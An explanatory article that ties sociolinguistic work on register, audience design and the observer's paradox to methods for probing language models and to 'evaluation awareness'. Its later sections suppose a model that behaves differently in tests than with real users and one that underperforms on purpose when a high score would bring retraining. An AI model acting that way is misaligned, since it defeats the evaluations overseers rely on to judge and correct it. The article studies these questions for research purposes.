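# How language models represent register, audience and social context

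## Register, audience and the tools for reading a model's internal states

A register is a variety of language associated with a situation of use, such as news reports, casual chat or exam questions. Linguists have measured how language changes between registers since the 1960s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by predicting it, one small piece at a time, across enormous collections of writing from all these situations. Researchers can inspect and alter the numbers a model computes along the way to test whether it encodes the situation a text comes from, and whether that encoding affects what the model writes. Being tested is a situation that matters especially for safety, because if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, test results are a poor guide to its behavior with real users.

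### One request, three registers

Suppose someone owes $1,200, can pay back $150 a month, and wants to know how long the debt will last. The question could go to a friend, to the office that holds the debt, or into a school exam:

- "hey so if i owe 1200 and pay back 150 a month how long am i stuck with this lol"
- "Dear Sir or Madam, I have an outstanding balance of $1,200 and propose to repay $150 per month. I would be grateful if you could confirm when the balance will be cleared."
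- "A borrower owes $1,200 and repays $150 each month. No interest is charged. After how many months is the debt cleared? (A) 6 (B) 8 (C) 10 (D) 12"

The answer is eight months in every case, and the cases differ mainly in register. In the textbook chapter *Dialects and Style*, Wolfram and Schilling-Estes tie registers to situations of use and dialects to groups of speakers. A Glaswegian who typed "stuck wi this" to the friend would add dialect without changing the situation. Style, in the narrow sense, means habits of wording that mark a person, group or text and that the situation does not require, such as ending every message with "lol". Genres, such as sermons and mystery novels, also belong to situations, but they are more ritualized and formulaic than registers and often involve performance. Format is the visible layout. The exam item would still sound like an exam without its four lettered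 options, and adding those options below the message to the friend would give it an exam's layout but not its register. Anyone who studies how models respond to tests has to distinguish format from register, because test prompts and real requests usually differ in both.

Register, genre and dialect are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. One scholar may call a register what another calls a genre, and Wolfram and Schilling-Estes point out that a speaker of vernacular African American English who moves to a formal tone may feel that she is changing both dialect and register. They prefer the term "repertoire" for the set of features a person can draw on. Counting features also avoids some of the disagreement over labels. Douglas Biber's multi-dimensional analysis uses such counts to find groups of grammatical features that rise and fall together across registers.

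The linguist Michael Halliday, working with Ruqaiya Hasan, described a situation by three values, called field, tenor and mode. Field is the event that the text belongs to, including its purpose and subject matter. Tenor is the relation among the participants, including their lasting and temporary roles. Mode is the part that language plays in the event, including whether it is spoken or written, and prepared or improvised. In the debt example, the tenor shifts from equals, to a debtor and an office, to an examiner and a candidate who may never meet. The mode shifts from typed chat, which is close to speech, to a letter and then to a printed multiple-choice question. The field also changes, even though the arithmetic is the same, because the debtor wants to find out the answer while the examiner already knows it.

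For Halliday and Hasan, a register is the set of meanings that people typically draw on under a given combination of these values. People who know the situation can therefore predict much of the wording, and they can also make a good guess at the situation from the wording alone. Wolfram and Schilling-Estes ask students to identify the features of a "math register" in sample problems, one of which ends with the command "Find the integers." The command comes from no particular person and nobody needs the integers, which is a fair clue that the sentence comes from a math problem. Linguists can analyze the prompts used to test language models as a register in the same way.

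### Attention and the observer's paradox

Halliday's scheme classifies situations but does not explain why a speaker's language changes with them, and sociolinguists have proposed competing explanations. They use "style" more broadly than the definition above, for any variation within one person's speech, so much of what they call style shifting is a change of register.

In the 1960s, the American linguist William Labov looked for order in the speech of New York City. According to an earlier description, pure chance determined whether a New Yorker pronounced the *r* in a word like *beard*. *The Isolation of Contextual Styles* (1972) describes the interview Labov designed to test that claim. Speakers answered questions, read a story aloud, read a list of words, and finally read pairs such as *god* and *guard*, which many New Yorkers pronounced alike. Each task drew more attention to pronunciation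 than the one before. For each task, Labov counted how often a feature occurred out of the times it could have occurred, so a speaker who dropped the *r* in 20 of 50 possible places scored 40 percent. Stigmatized pronunciations became rarer from task to task, in one social class after another. Labov concluded that styles lie along a single dimension, the amount of attention a speaker pays to speech, and that more attention produces more formal speech.

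Speech at the casual end of the scale was the hardest to record. Labov thought unselfconscious speech was the most regular and revealed the most about how a language is changing, but an interview is a formal occasion however friendly the interviewer is. The University of Bamberg's *General terms and ideas* gives the usual definition of this problem, known as the observer's paradox: linguists want to know how people talk when they aren't being observed, but can only find out by observing them. Labov looked for moments when the interview became less formal, such as when people spoke to their children or opened a beer. He found that casual speech came most often at the end, when the interviewer had packed up and stood with one hand on the doorknob.

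Labov's most striking case was a woman he called Dolly R. She had seemed relaxed and informal with him. Then the telephone rang, Labov left the room, and she told a cousin the latest family news while the recorder kept running. He reports that the two stretches of speech differ so much that most listeners cannot believe they come from one person. He concluded that, for some speakers, his techniques had made their speech more casual but had not brought out their everyday speech.

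However, the way Dolly R. spoke on the phone call has two explanations. She did not know that the machine was recording her, so she may have been paying less attention to her speech. She was also talking to her family instead of a linguist.

### Audience design

In *Language style as audience design* (1984), Bell argued that speakers change style because the listener changes. He began with the main experimental evidence for attention as the cause, a study by the psychologist George Mahl. Mahl played white noise through earphones so that his subjects could not hear themselves, and had them speak either facing the interviewer or turned away. Labov had counted how one subject pronounced *th* in words like *then*. Bell added the same man's *th* in words like *thing*, estimating the percentages from published figures. The table gives the share of standard pronunciations.

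| Sound and condition | Facing the interviewer | Turned away |
|---|---|---|
| *then* words, no noise | 82% | 78% |
| *then* words, noise | 69% | 65% |
| *thing* words, no noise | 96% | 72% |
| *thing* words, noise | 86% | 77% |

Turning away lowered the use of standard forms in all four comparisons, once by 24 points. Noise lowered it in three and raised it in the fourth. The average drop was about 10 points for turning away and about 8 for noise. This difference is small and comes from a single speaker, and noise had the larger effect on the *then* words. Still, blocking the speaker's voice with noise did not have the clearly larger effect we would expect if attention to one's own voice were the real cause.

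Other observations are stronger evidence against Labov's scale. People sometimes pay close attention to their speech to make it less standard. Wolfram and Schilling-Estes describe islanders on Ocracoke, off North Carolina, who exaggerate their local accent for tourists and sound more vernacular when they do so than in casual talk with relatives. Bell treats attention as at most a mechanism through which a situation affects style. Even if attention correlated perfectly with style, it would still be unclear what in the situation had raised the speaker's attention.

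Bell's own answer came from radio news in New Zealand, where two stations of the same public broadcaster shared studios and newscasters, who might alternate between them during the day. In *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, he recounts measuring the *t* between vowels, which some speakers voice so that *writer* sounds like *rider*. All four newscasters he recorded on both stations voiced it at consistently different rates on National Radio, which had the higher-status audience, and on the local community station. The listeners differed, but the institution, studio, genre and mix of topics were the same, and so, presumably, was the attention the newscasters gave to reading a bulletin.

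According to the resulting theory, which Bell called audience design, speakers vary their language mainly in response to who is listening. He sorted listeners by whether the speaker knows they are there, accepts them as participants in the conversation ("ratifies" them) and addresses them. An addressee meets all three conditions. An auditor is known and ratified but not addressed, an overhearer is known but not ratified, and an eavesdropper is not known to be there. The theory predicts that addressees affect speech most, auditors less and overhearers least, while eavesdroppers, by definition, cannot affect it.

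Some evidence fits the ranking closely. Bell cites a speaker of Hawaiian creole who shifted markedly toward standard English when he addressed a researcher, and about half as far when the researcher was present but not addressed. Bell also held that people build their range of styles from the differences they hear between social groups, so one person's shifts should be smaller than the differences between groups. They usually are, but in a study of Tehran Persian, one vowel varied by at most 17 percentage points between groups and by 94 points between styles. Bell suggested that strong customs of deference there make people respond more to their audience.

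Speakers may also adjust their speech to people who are absent, which complicates the theory further. The linguists John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox recorded an African American teenager, "Foxy Boston," in several interviews over six years. As the theory predicts, she generally used more vernacular features with African American interviewers than with a European American one. But she used unexpectedly few in one interview with the African American pair. Wolfram and Schilling-Estes note that she was then attending a mostly European American high school, and they suggest that she was orienting her speech to absent standard speakers. Bell calls this referee design. This reading is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because when speech does not match the audience present, an analyst can usually find an absent audience that it does match.

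The Welsh linguist Nikolas Coupland has made related criticisms, and Bell lists eight of them and accepts some. One is that the radio study relies on elimination, attributing to the audience whatever the other factors don't explain. Another is that the theory gives too little weight to speakers' own aims. Bell is also tentative about his proposal that topic and setting affect how people speak by calling certain audiences to mind, so that someone talking about education, for example, speaks as they would to a teacher.

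If Bell is even roughly right, the observer's paradox needs restating, and *Cleaning up for company* (Wertheim, 2006) restates it. In her account, how people speak in front of a fieldworker depends on the social role they see the fieldworker as having and on the fieldworker's participant role in the event, so observation doesn't have a single effect that is either present or absent. A fieldworker who asks questions is an addressee, while one who sits quietly at the table is an auditor and, by Bell's ranking, should affect the talk less. People could still talk quite differently in front of a quiet guest than in front of a quiet inspector, because the two have different social roles.

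*Finding out about children's language* (Labov, 2025), a talk given in Hawaii in 1971 and only recently published in a journal, describes a verbal test in a mainland American kindergarten. An adult asked children questions whose answers she already knew ("What grade are you in?") and told them to make up a story about a photograph. Most said as little as possible. One girl, Eunice, stayed silent after four prompts in a row, the last time for ten seconds. Labov then brought a rabbit to the school. He sent four children into a side room with it and told them that it was nervous and needed someone to keep talking to it. With a tape recorder in plain view throughout, the children argued, explained and joked, and one six-year-old built a chain of "the more … the more" clauses about who would end up paying the rabbit's doctor.

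Labov had the children talk among friends, with no adult present, and gave them a reason to speak and a listener who could not judge what they said. Because he made these changes together, the comparison cannot show which mattered most, but it does show that a visible recorder does not necessarily silence children. The psychologists who ran the test had taken the children's silence as a measure of their ability, and the school enrolled them in a drill program designed for children with no language worth considering.

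### Reading a model's internal states

Bell had to infer the newscasters' sense of their audience from how they pronounced consonants. Researchers can look for the corresponding information in a language model directly, by examining its internal states.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens, and after the last layer the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The numbers at each layer for each token are the model's activations. A 40-token message in a model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per token at each layer produces 12 million activations, so researchers have to choose which ones to examine. Many use the activations from one middle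 layer at the final token, which can include information from the whole message.

To find out whether those 5,000 numbers encode the register of a message, a researcher might record them for a thousand messages to friends and a thousand to officials, and then fit a linear probe. The probe computes a score, w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until messages to officials score high and messages to friends score low. The researcher then tests the probe on messages that weren't used in training. Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the register from simpler features in the activations, and its success would reveal little about how the model organizes the information.

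Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve." If one message is picked at random from each class, the AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks the two correctly. Suppose two official messages score 0.9 and 0.6 and two friendly ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The probe ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a probe can have a high AUROC on new material and still misclassify much of it, if all the scores have shifted to one side of the cutoff that the researcher chose earlier.

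An even simpler method than fitting weights is to average the activations for the official messages and subtract the average for the friendly ones. This gives a difference-of-means direction, v = mean(h, official) − mean(h, friendly), and a new message scores high if its activations point along v. But v includes every average difference between the two sets, so if the official messages are longer and mention money more often, v also reflects length and money. Researchers therefore try to build the sets from minimal pairs, two texts that differ in exactly one chosen respect, so that the subtraction cancels the rest. Labov used the same logic for a single sound with *god* and *guard*.

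Researchers can also use a direction to change the model's output. In steering, they add it to the activations while the model is writing, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and compare the output with and without the addition. If v captures formality, a reply to the friend's message should become more formal. They can also remove the direction by subtracting from h its component along v. Careful researchers repeat the procedure with random directions of the same length, since a large enough change in any direction disturbs the text.

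Probes and mean differences find only what a researcher has labeled in advance, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of many features, often tens of thousands, and then rebuild the list from them. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt list. It also penalizes total feature activity, which forces the network to describe each token with only a few active features. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and name it, perhaps "formal complaint." The name is a human guess and the rebuilt list is never exact, but the method can find distinctions that nobody thought to look for.

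### Decodable information and used information

Suppose a probe separates messages to friends from messages to officials with an AUROC of 0.99. Register can then be decoded from the activations, but this alone is weak evidence of anything interesting, because the activations come from text that already differs in words such as "hey" and "Dear Sir or Madam". A fair test compares the probe with a surface baseline, a classifier that sees only the words or characters of the input. If counting words also yields 0.99, the probe's score is no evidence that the model encodes anything beyond vocabulary.

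A probe can beat its baseline even if the model doesn't use the information, that is, even if changing the information would not change the model's output. Sociolinguistics has a close parallel. In some American dialects *hock* and *hawk* sound the same, so a linguist can learn something about a speaker's origins from the merged vowel. But speakers hardly vary it from one situation to another, and listeners in the community do not react to it. Labov called such features indicators, and he used the term markers for features that people do shift and judge, like the New York *r*. An outsider can learn social information from both kinds, but Bell stresses that only markers play a part in how people adapt to one another.

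To test whether a model uses information about register or audience, researchers can keep the text fixed, change the activations thought to carry that information, and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can do this by steering, which adds a direction to the activations, or by removing the direction, but both methods can mislead. Steering may push activations into a state that no real text would produce, so a strong effect shows that the direction can influence the output but is weaker evidence that it normally does. Removal may have no effect, even if the model uses the information, because the model also stores it elsewhere. The evidence for use is strongest when adding and removing the direction have opposite effects and random directions have neither effect.

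### Evaluation, deployment and evaluation awareness

An evaluation tests a model under conditions the testers have arranged, to measure what it can do or how it tends to behave. Deployment is ordinary use by real users. Developers run evaluations to predict behavior in deployment, and they face a difficulty like Labov's, since the behavior they most want to know about happens outside the test. Testers who disguise an evaluation as an ordinary request are in effect trying to become eavesdroppers in Bell's sense. The disguise works only if nothing in the wording, layout or scenario reveals that it is a test.

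Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, whether or not it says so or acts on it. The term doesn't imply consciousness, and it can refer to three findings, each with its own kind of evidence. A model represents the difference if its activations separate tests from real requests, which researchers can check by comparing a probe with a surface baseline. It states the difference if its output, or the reasoning it writes before answering, includes a remark such as "this looks like a test." It acts on the difference if its behavior changes because of it, for example if it refuses a harmful request in a test but complies when a user makes the same request.

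Any of these can occur without visible signs of the others. A model may represent the difference and never mention it, so a search of its written reasoning would find nothing. It may write that a prompt looks like a test merely because people often write that about such prompts, and then answer as it would have anyway. Differences in behavior are just as ambiguous by themselves, because a model may refuse more often in tests only because the test requests are more blatant than real ones. To show that a model acts on the distinction, researchers have to vary the signs of a test while holding the request constant, or alter the representation directly and watch what the model does.

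## Why predicting text rewards inferring the social situation

During pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns only to predict the next word (strictly, the next token) from text that isn't labeled with its author, audience or purpose. There is still a theoretical reason to expect the model to encode the situation in which a text is used, since the next word depends on that situation and the text so far contains evidence about it.

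### The predictive argument

Write w for the next word, c for the preceding text and s for the situation. Then

p(w | c) = Σₛ p(w | s, c) · p(s | c)

The overall chance of a word is the average of its chances in each possible situation, weighted by how likely the text is to come from that situation.

Estimating s improves prediction, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there are only two situations, chats and formal letters, and that at some point in a text the next word is "lol" 20% of the time in chats and 0.1% of the time in letters. A predictor that always weights the two situations equally gives "lol" a probability of about 10%. If the text began with "hey so", a predictor that estimates s might put the chance of a chat at 98%, which raises the probability of "lol" to 19.6%. Training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word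 that came next, so when that word is "lol", the second predictor's penalty is about one bit smaller. Estimating s can similarly reduce the penalty on greetings, pronouns, contractions and everything else that varies with register.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same sum to explain how models learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. In their theory, a single hidden concept governs each training document, such as the usual order of a Wikipedia biography: name, nationality, then occupation. They proved that for an ideal predictor, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, provided the concepts' predictions differ enough. Small networks they trained on synthetic documents with hidden concepts did learn from examples, and this ability depended on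 those concepts. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue more generally that prediction forces a model to adapt to context, especially when the training text mixes several sources and each sequence comes from only one. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applies similar reasoning to authors, arguing that a model can infer properties of a text's likely author and that these can then influence what the model writes.

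All this assumes that situations recur. If every letter to an official followed its own rules, reading a million of them would not help a model predict the next one. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) also gives each document a hidden context, but at first assumes nothing about what the contexts have in common. In that case, training on many documents allows no faster learning than counting which words follow which short sequences.

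### Varieties of language in the training text

Linguists have good reasons to think that social situations affect language in regular ways. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) define a variety of language as a population of texts that share a dialect, a register, a period or some combination of these. Any collection of texts represents some variety, even if its compilers cannot say which. They conclude that language models model varieties of language, each containing many smaller ones.

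Grieve and colleagues also point out that a narrow variety must contain less variation than a broad one that includes it. This is why a model predicts customer-service transcripts more accurately after further training on them. A model that recognizes such a transcript from its opening lines can get some of the same benefit without the extra training. On this account, how likely the model considers each situation before reading any of the text depends on that situation's share of the training text. However, they are arguing for a way to compile training text, and they illustrate it with hypothetical models, so the evidence for regular differences between varieties has to come from measurements.

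In the widest comparison, *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages*, Li, Dunn and Nini (2022) compared tweets with Wikipedia articles. Both are public, written and digital, but a tweet has one known author writing to followers, while an encyclopedia article can have any number of contributors and aims to inform. For each language, they took 10,000-word samples, counted the 5,000 most common words or short strings of letters, and measured how well the frequency rankings of two samples agreed. They chose what to count from separate material, such as film subtitles and Bible translations, to avoid favoring either register.

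Tweets and Wikipedia articles formed distinct groups in all 60 languages. The researchers added a third collection of general web pages and used a simple cutoff to judge whether two samples came from the same collection. These judgments were at least 95% accurate in 49 languages, and the lowest accuracy was 88%, in Hindi and Japanese. Web pages, which range from forums to sales copy, were less uniform than tweets or Wikipedia articles in every language except Amharic and Haitian.

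Li and colleagues conclude that register variation is universal, but their evidence comes from only two internet registers. Their counts also reflect differences in topic. Links and punctuation probably don't explain the results, because Li and Dunn (2022), in *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages*, standardized these before comparing texts in 39 languages, and the method still worked. These results matter for prediction because the situation affects the frequencies of very common words and letter strings, so a model that estimates the situation can improve its predictions almost everywhere. But a 40-word prompt provides far less evidence than 10,000 words, unless it contains an unusually strong cue.

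### A benchmark question and a user's request

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. We can use the method in Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* to decide whether benchmark questions form a register. An analyst describes the situation, finds the linguistic features that are common throughout the texts, and explains how those features serve the situation. Conversation, for example, is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are interacting directly.

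Gracheva (2023) reproduces Biber and Conrad's full checklist for describing situations. The table applies the checklist's main headings to the exam item about the $1,200 debt and to the casual version of the question, now typed to a chatbot.

| Characteristic | Benchmark question | Real user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | A team of question writers; any model that takes the test; researchers who read the scores | One person and one chatbot |
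| Relations | The writers know the answer and judge the reply | The user does not know the answer and can object or ask again |
| Channel | Writing, sent by a program along with many other questions | Writing, typed into a chat window |
| Production | Planned, edited and checked for a single right answer | Typed quickly, with little or no revision |
| Purpose | To measure ability | To find out how long the debt will last |
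| Topic | Arithmetic, with a debt as the pretext | The user's own debt |

These differences explain much of the wording. The exam item's writer won't be there to answer follow-up questions, so they have to rule out complications in advance ("No interest is charged"). They write "a borrower" because the debt belongs to no one in particular, and the four options allow a program to mark the answer. The user writes "i" and doesn't mention interest, but can supply the rate if the chatbot asks. Exam-style benchmark questions therefore meet Biber and Conrad's definition of a register. So do requests to chatbots, although Grieve and colleagues note that dialogue between people and machines is a new variety that is still diversifying.

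Prompts can differ greatly from one test to another. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares the prompts in two benchmarks. The 80 prompts in MT-Bench, which researchers wrote, average 92 tokens. The 1,024 in WildBench, which come from real conversations with chatbots, average 499 and also scored higher for complexity. WildBench's compilers were looking for difficult requests, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how tests differ from ordinary use. When a researcher sends a WildBench prompt to a model, the words are the same as when the user first typed them, but the participants and purpose have changed. No predictor can detect that change from the text alone.

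Some tests have a model act through software tools, for example by reading files or sending email. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), testers in an audit simulate the results that the tools return, while in deployment the results come from a real environment and the user is a real person or an AI system that is open about being one. A model could recognize a test from a poorly simulated inbox as clearly as from a multiple-choice question with four lettered options.

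### From cues to a probability

How strongly a cue suggests that a prompt is a test depends on how much more common the cue is in tests than in real requests. The probability that the prompt is a test also depends on how common tests are overall. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 2% of prompts are tests, so 10,000 prompts contain 200 tests and 9,800 real requests. A four-option layout appears in 80% of the tests and 2% of the requests, which makes it 40 times as common in tests. A sentence that rules out complications, like "No interest is charged", is five times as common in tests. The two cues are independent within each group, meaning that this sentence is equally common in prompts with and without the four options.

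| Prompts that contain | Tests | Real requests | Chance of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Four options | 160 | 196 | 45% |
| Four options and a sentence ruling out complications | 80 | about 20 | 80% |
| Four options and "Answer with a single letter" | 144 | 147 | 49% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results by multiplying odds. The odds of a test start at 2 to 98. The layout multiplies them by 40, giving 80 to 98, or 45%. The independent cue multiplies them by 5, giving 400 to 98, or 80%.

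The last row shows what happens when cues overlap. In this example, the instruction to answer with a single letter appears only where there are options to choose from. By itself it is a strong cue, because it appears in 72% of tests and only 1.5% of requests, a ratio of 48. But once the four options have appeared, the instruction is likely in either case. It appears in 90% of tests with options and 75% of requests with options, so it raises the odds of a test by a factor of only 1.2. A predictor that had already counted the options and then multiplied the odds by 48 would count much of the same evidence twice, and would put the chance of a test at about 98% instead of 49%.

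The starting share matters just as much. If one prompt in a thousand were a test, the four options would raise the chance to only about 4%. A model's initial estimate presumably reflects its training text, which may contain far more exam questions than its users will send. It could therefore mistake many real requests, such as a student's pasted homework, for tests. The layout is only evidence about the situation, so *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies the two separately.

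Small networks can combine cues in roughly this way. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examines 45 networks trained on short sequences whose tokens share a hidden cause. After the step that combines two tokens, the activations were very nearly the sum of one contribution from each token, and one direction in them tracked which value of the cause the evidence favored. Adding works here because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, but it is correct only for independent cues. The signs that a real prompt is a test are not independent, so a model that just added them up would be overconfident.

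### Local associations or one estimate of the situation

The formula alone is weak support for the claim that models represent situations. It is true of any variable s, including the phase of the moon when the text was written. A perfect predictor's probabilities would satisfy it whether or not the network ever computes p(s | c). *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) relies on a stronger assumption, that the preceding text affects the next word only through the hidden concepts. Register alone can't satisfy this assumption, because knowing that a text is a formal letter isn't enough to predict whether the next word is "balance" or "month".

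A model might instead predict well from many local associations. "(A) 6" makes "(B)" likely, "Dear Sir" makes "or Madam" likely, and a lowercase "i" makes another lowercase "i" likely later. Enough of these associations could produce text in a convincing register, even if nothing in the activations represented the register as a whole.

Experiments suggest that language models can infer hidden variables from context, at least in simplified settings. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports tests of language models on sequences generated by artificial processes with hidden states. Linear probes could recover the probability of each hidden state from the models' activations, which contained more information about these probabilities than first-order correlations between tokens could supply.

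Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. He had a model write documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions, which he arranged in a ring. The active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbors. He then trained a small network on the text alone. An ideal observer that knew how the steering worked could identify the active direction 76% of the time. A linear readout of the small network's activations identified it 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

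However, a second network reached 52% on the same documents, even though its training text had switched among the eight directions at random and so had no ring to learn. Most of the success therefore came from recognizing each direction by its effect on the words. The first network's average activations for the eight directions fitted the true ring order better than any of the 2,519 alternatives, so it had also learned something about the ring. But Jerpelea only decoded this information from the activations, which doesn't show that the network's predictions depended on it.

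To tell a single estimate from a collection of associations, researchers would have to change the supposed estimate and see what else changes. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes such a test for networks that track two hidden variables at once. The experimenters overwrite the part of the activations that encodes one variable and compare the network's next-token probabilities with three exact predictions. If the network doesn't use the edited part, the probabilities should stay the same. If it uses that part as a separate estimate, they should match the correct prediction with only that variable changed. If the edit has disturbed everything, they may look like predictions for an unrelated sequence.

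The equivalent test for register would change the model's internal representation of the situation from "exam" to "message to a friend" without changing its representation of the debt. If the model has a single reusable estimate of the situation, pronouns, contractions and punctuation should all shift together, the sums of money should stay the same, and the edit should work on prompts that signal an exam in different ways. If the model has only local associations, an edit found using exam questions with lettered options should have little effect on those without them. Natural text provides no exact answer to compare the edited predictions with, but the model's predictions for a matching message to a friend could serve as a rough baseline.

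### Recognizing a test without acting on it

The formula also explains why a model that represents the difference between a test and a reply to a user may not act on it. The weights on the situations affect the prediction only where the situations predict different words. If "eight" is equally likely to come next in both, the model gives it the same probability whether it puts the chance of a test at 2% or 80%.

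*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) compared several measures of evaluation awareness across open-weight models. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant. This is roughly what we would expect if recognizing a test and responding to it are largely separate, although noisy measurements would also weaken the correlations. The results also suggest that the predictive argument is incomplete. Larger models generally predict text better, yet a tenfold increase in size raised the AUROC for recognizing test transcripts by only about 0.07. Training models to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, although some of this gain may come from the models understanding the question better.

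Where behavior differs, the reason may be ordinary register. A model that replies "B" to the exam item and "eight months, hang in there" to the user has adapted to each situation as a person would, and it needs no aim of its own to do that. To find more specific evidence of a motive, researchers could keep the request and its layout fixed and vary only what supposedly depends on the result, such as whether a high score will lead to retraining. Register wouldn't explain why a model started getting the arithmetic wrong when a high score had a bad consequence. If the model did so reliably, and only when the prompt made that consequence clear, a motive would be a much more plausible explanation.

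## Corpus measurements of register in model-written text

Researchers can study how well models adapt to a situation without examining their internals. They have the models write news reports, stories or conversations, then count the grammatical features in the text. Most of this work uses multi-dimensional analysis, which Biber developed in the 1980s to compare speech with writing.

### From counts to dimension scores

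*Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019) describes Biber's original procedure. Biber used a program to count 67 features in each text of a varied collection of spoken and written British English. The features included contractions, past-tense verbs and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "repayment"). He converted the counts to rates per 1,000 words so that texts of different lengths could be compared, which gave a list of 67 numbers for each text.

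Factor analysis then finds features whose rates rise and fall together from text to text. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to use "you" and verbs like "think" often, and to have relatively few nouns and long words. The analysis summarizes this pattern as a factor and gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1. A person has to interpret the factor by looking at what the heavily weighted features have in common and which kinds of text score high or low. Biber called this factor "involved versus informational production", with conversation near the involved end and academic prose near the informational end.

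He interpreted seven factors, and most studies of language models use the first six:

| Dimension | Features at one end | Features at the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved or informational | Contractions, "you", present tense | Nouns, long words, adjectives before nouns |
| 2. Narrative or non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she" | Few of these |
| 3. Explicit or situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalizations | Adverbs of time and place, like "here" |
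| 4. Openly persuasive or neutral | Infinitives, "will", "must", "if" clauses | Few of these |
| 5. Abstract or non-abstract | Passives | Few of these |
| 6. Elaborated on the spot or integrated | "That" clauses, "this" and "those" | Few of these |

Argamon reports that later studies of other collections found largely the same dimensions, but the mix of texts does affect which dimensions appear. In a study of Twitter, one dimension mainly reflected tweet length.

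To score a new text, researchers first standardize each feature's rate by subtracting the feature's average in a reference collection and dividing by its standard deviation. This keeps common features such as nouns from outweighing rare ones. The text's score on a dimension is the sum of the standardized rates for the positive features minus the sum for the negative ones.

Suppose the person with the $1,200 debt chats with a friend for 400 words and uses 22 contractions, or 55 per 1,000 words. If the reference average is 15 per 1,000 words and the standard deviation is 20, the standardized rate is (55 − 15) / 20 = +2. The table compares this chat with a formal letter and a model-written chat on four features of the first dimension. All the numbers are invented.

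| Feature | Average (standard deviation) | Real chat | Formal letter | Model's chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions (positive) | 15 (20) | 55 → +2.0 | 0 → −0.75 | 30 → +0.75 |
| "You" (positive) | 10 (10) | 25 → +1.5 | 10 → 0 | 20 → +1.0 |
| Nouns (negative) | 180 (40) | 120 → −1.5 | 240 → +1.5 | 180 → 0 |
| Adjectives before nouns (negative) | 60 (20) | 30 → −1.5 | 80 → +1.0 | 70 → +0.5 |
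| **Score** | | **+6.5** | **−3.25** | **+1.25** |

The real chat scores (2.0 + 1.5) − (−1.5 − 1.5) = 6.5. The model's chat is still more involved than the letter, but its score is closer to the letter's than to the real chat's. Every sentence in the model's chat could be acceptable in a real one, because the difference lies in how often each feature occurs.

### Continuing a human text

The best-known study of this kind is *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024). They gave six models the first 500 or so words of thousands of human texts, asked for 500 more "in the same style, tone, and diction", and compared each model's continuation with the human author's. The main collection contained academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs, and film and television scripts. It had 8,290 texts after they dropped those for which any model refused or gave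 an unusable answer, and a second collection supplied another 9,615.

Two of the models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The other four were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes. A base model has had only pretraining and continues the text it is given, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to answer questions and carry out tasks, as a chatbot does.

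All four tuned models wrote denser, more noun-heavy prose than people did. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalizations at 2.1 times, but it used passives without "by" about half as often as people did. The base models were much closer to human rates. Larger models generally showed the same patterns as smaller ones.

A classifier using only 66 of Biber's features was 66% accurate at identifying which of the seven sources had written a text, compared with 14% for guessing. It labeled only 4.2% of model texts as human. A simpler classifier, used to distinguish human texts from those of one model at a time, was about 75% accurate for the base models and usually over 90% accurate for the tuned ones.

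GPT-4o also chose words without regard to register. It used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Both words fit in a novel but stand out in a news report or an academic article.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human or Is It AI?*, Reinhart explains the results by saying that people adapt their writing to the situation, while models "write a certain way" and don't necessarily adapt. Average rates alone cannot show that models adapt too little, because a model that doubled its nominalizations in every register would still vary as much between registers as people do, only around a different average. Researchers would need to find larger errors in some registers than in others.

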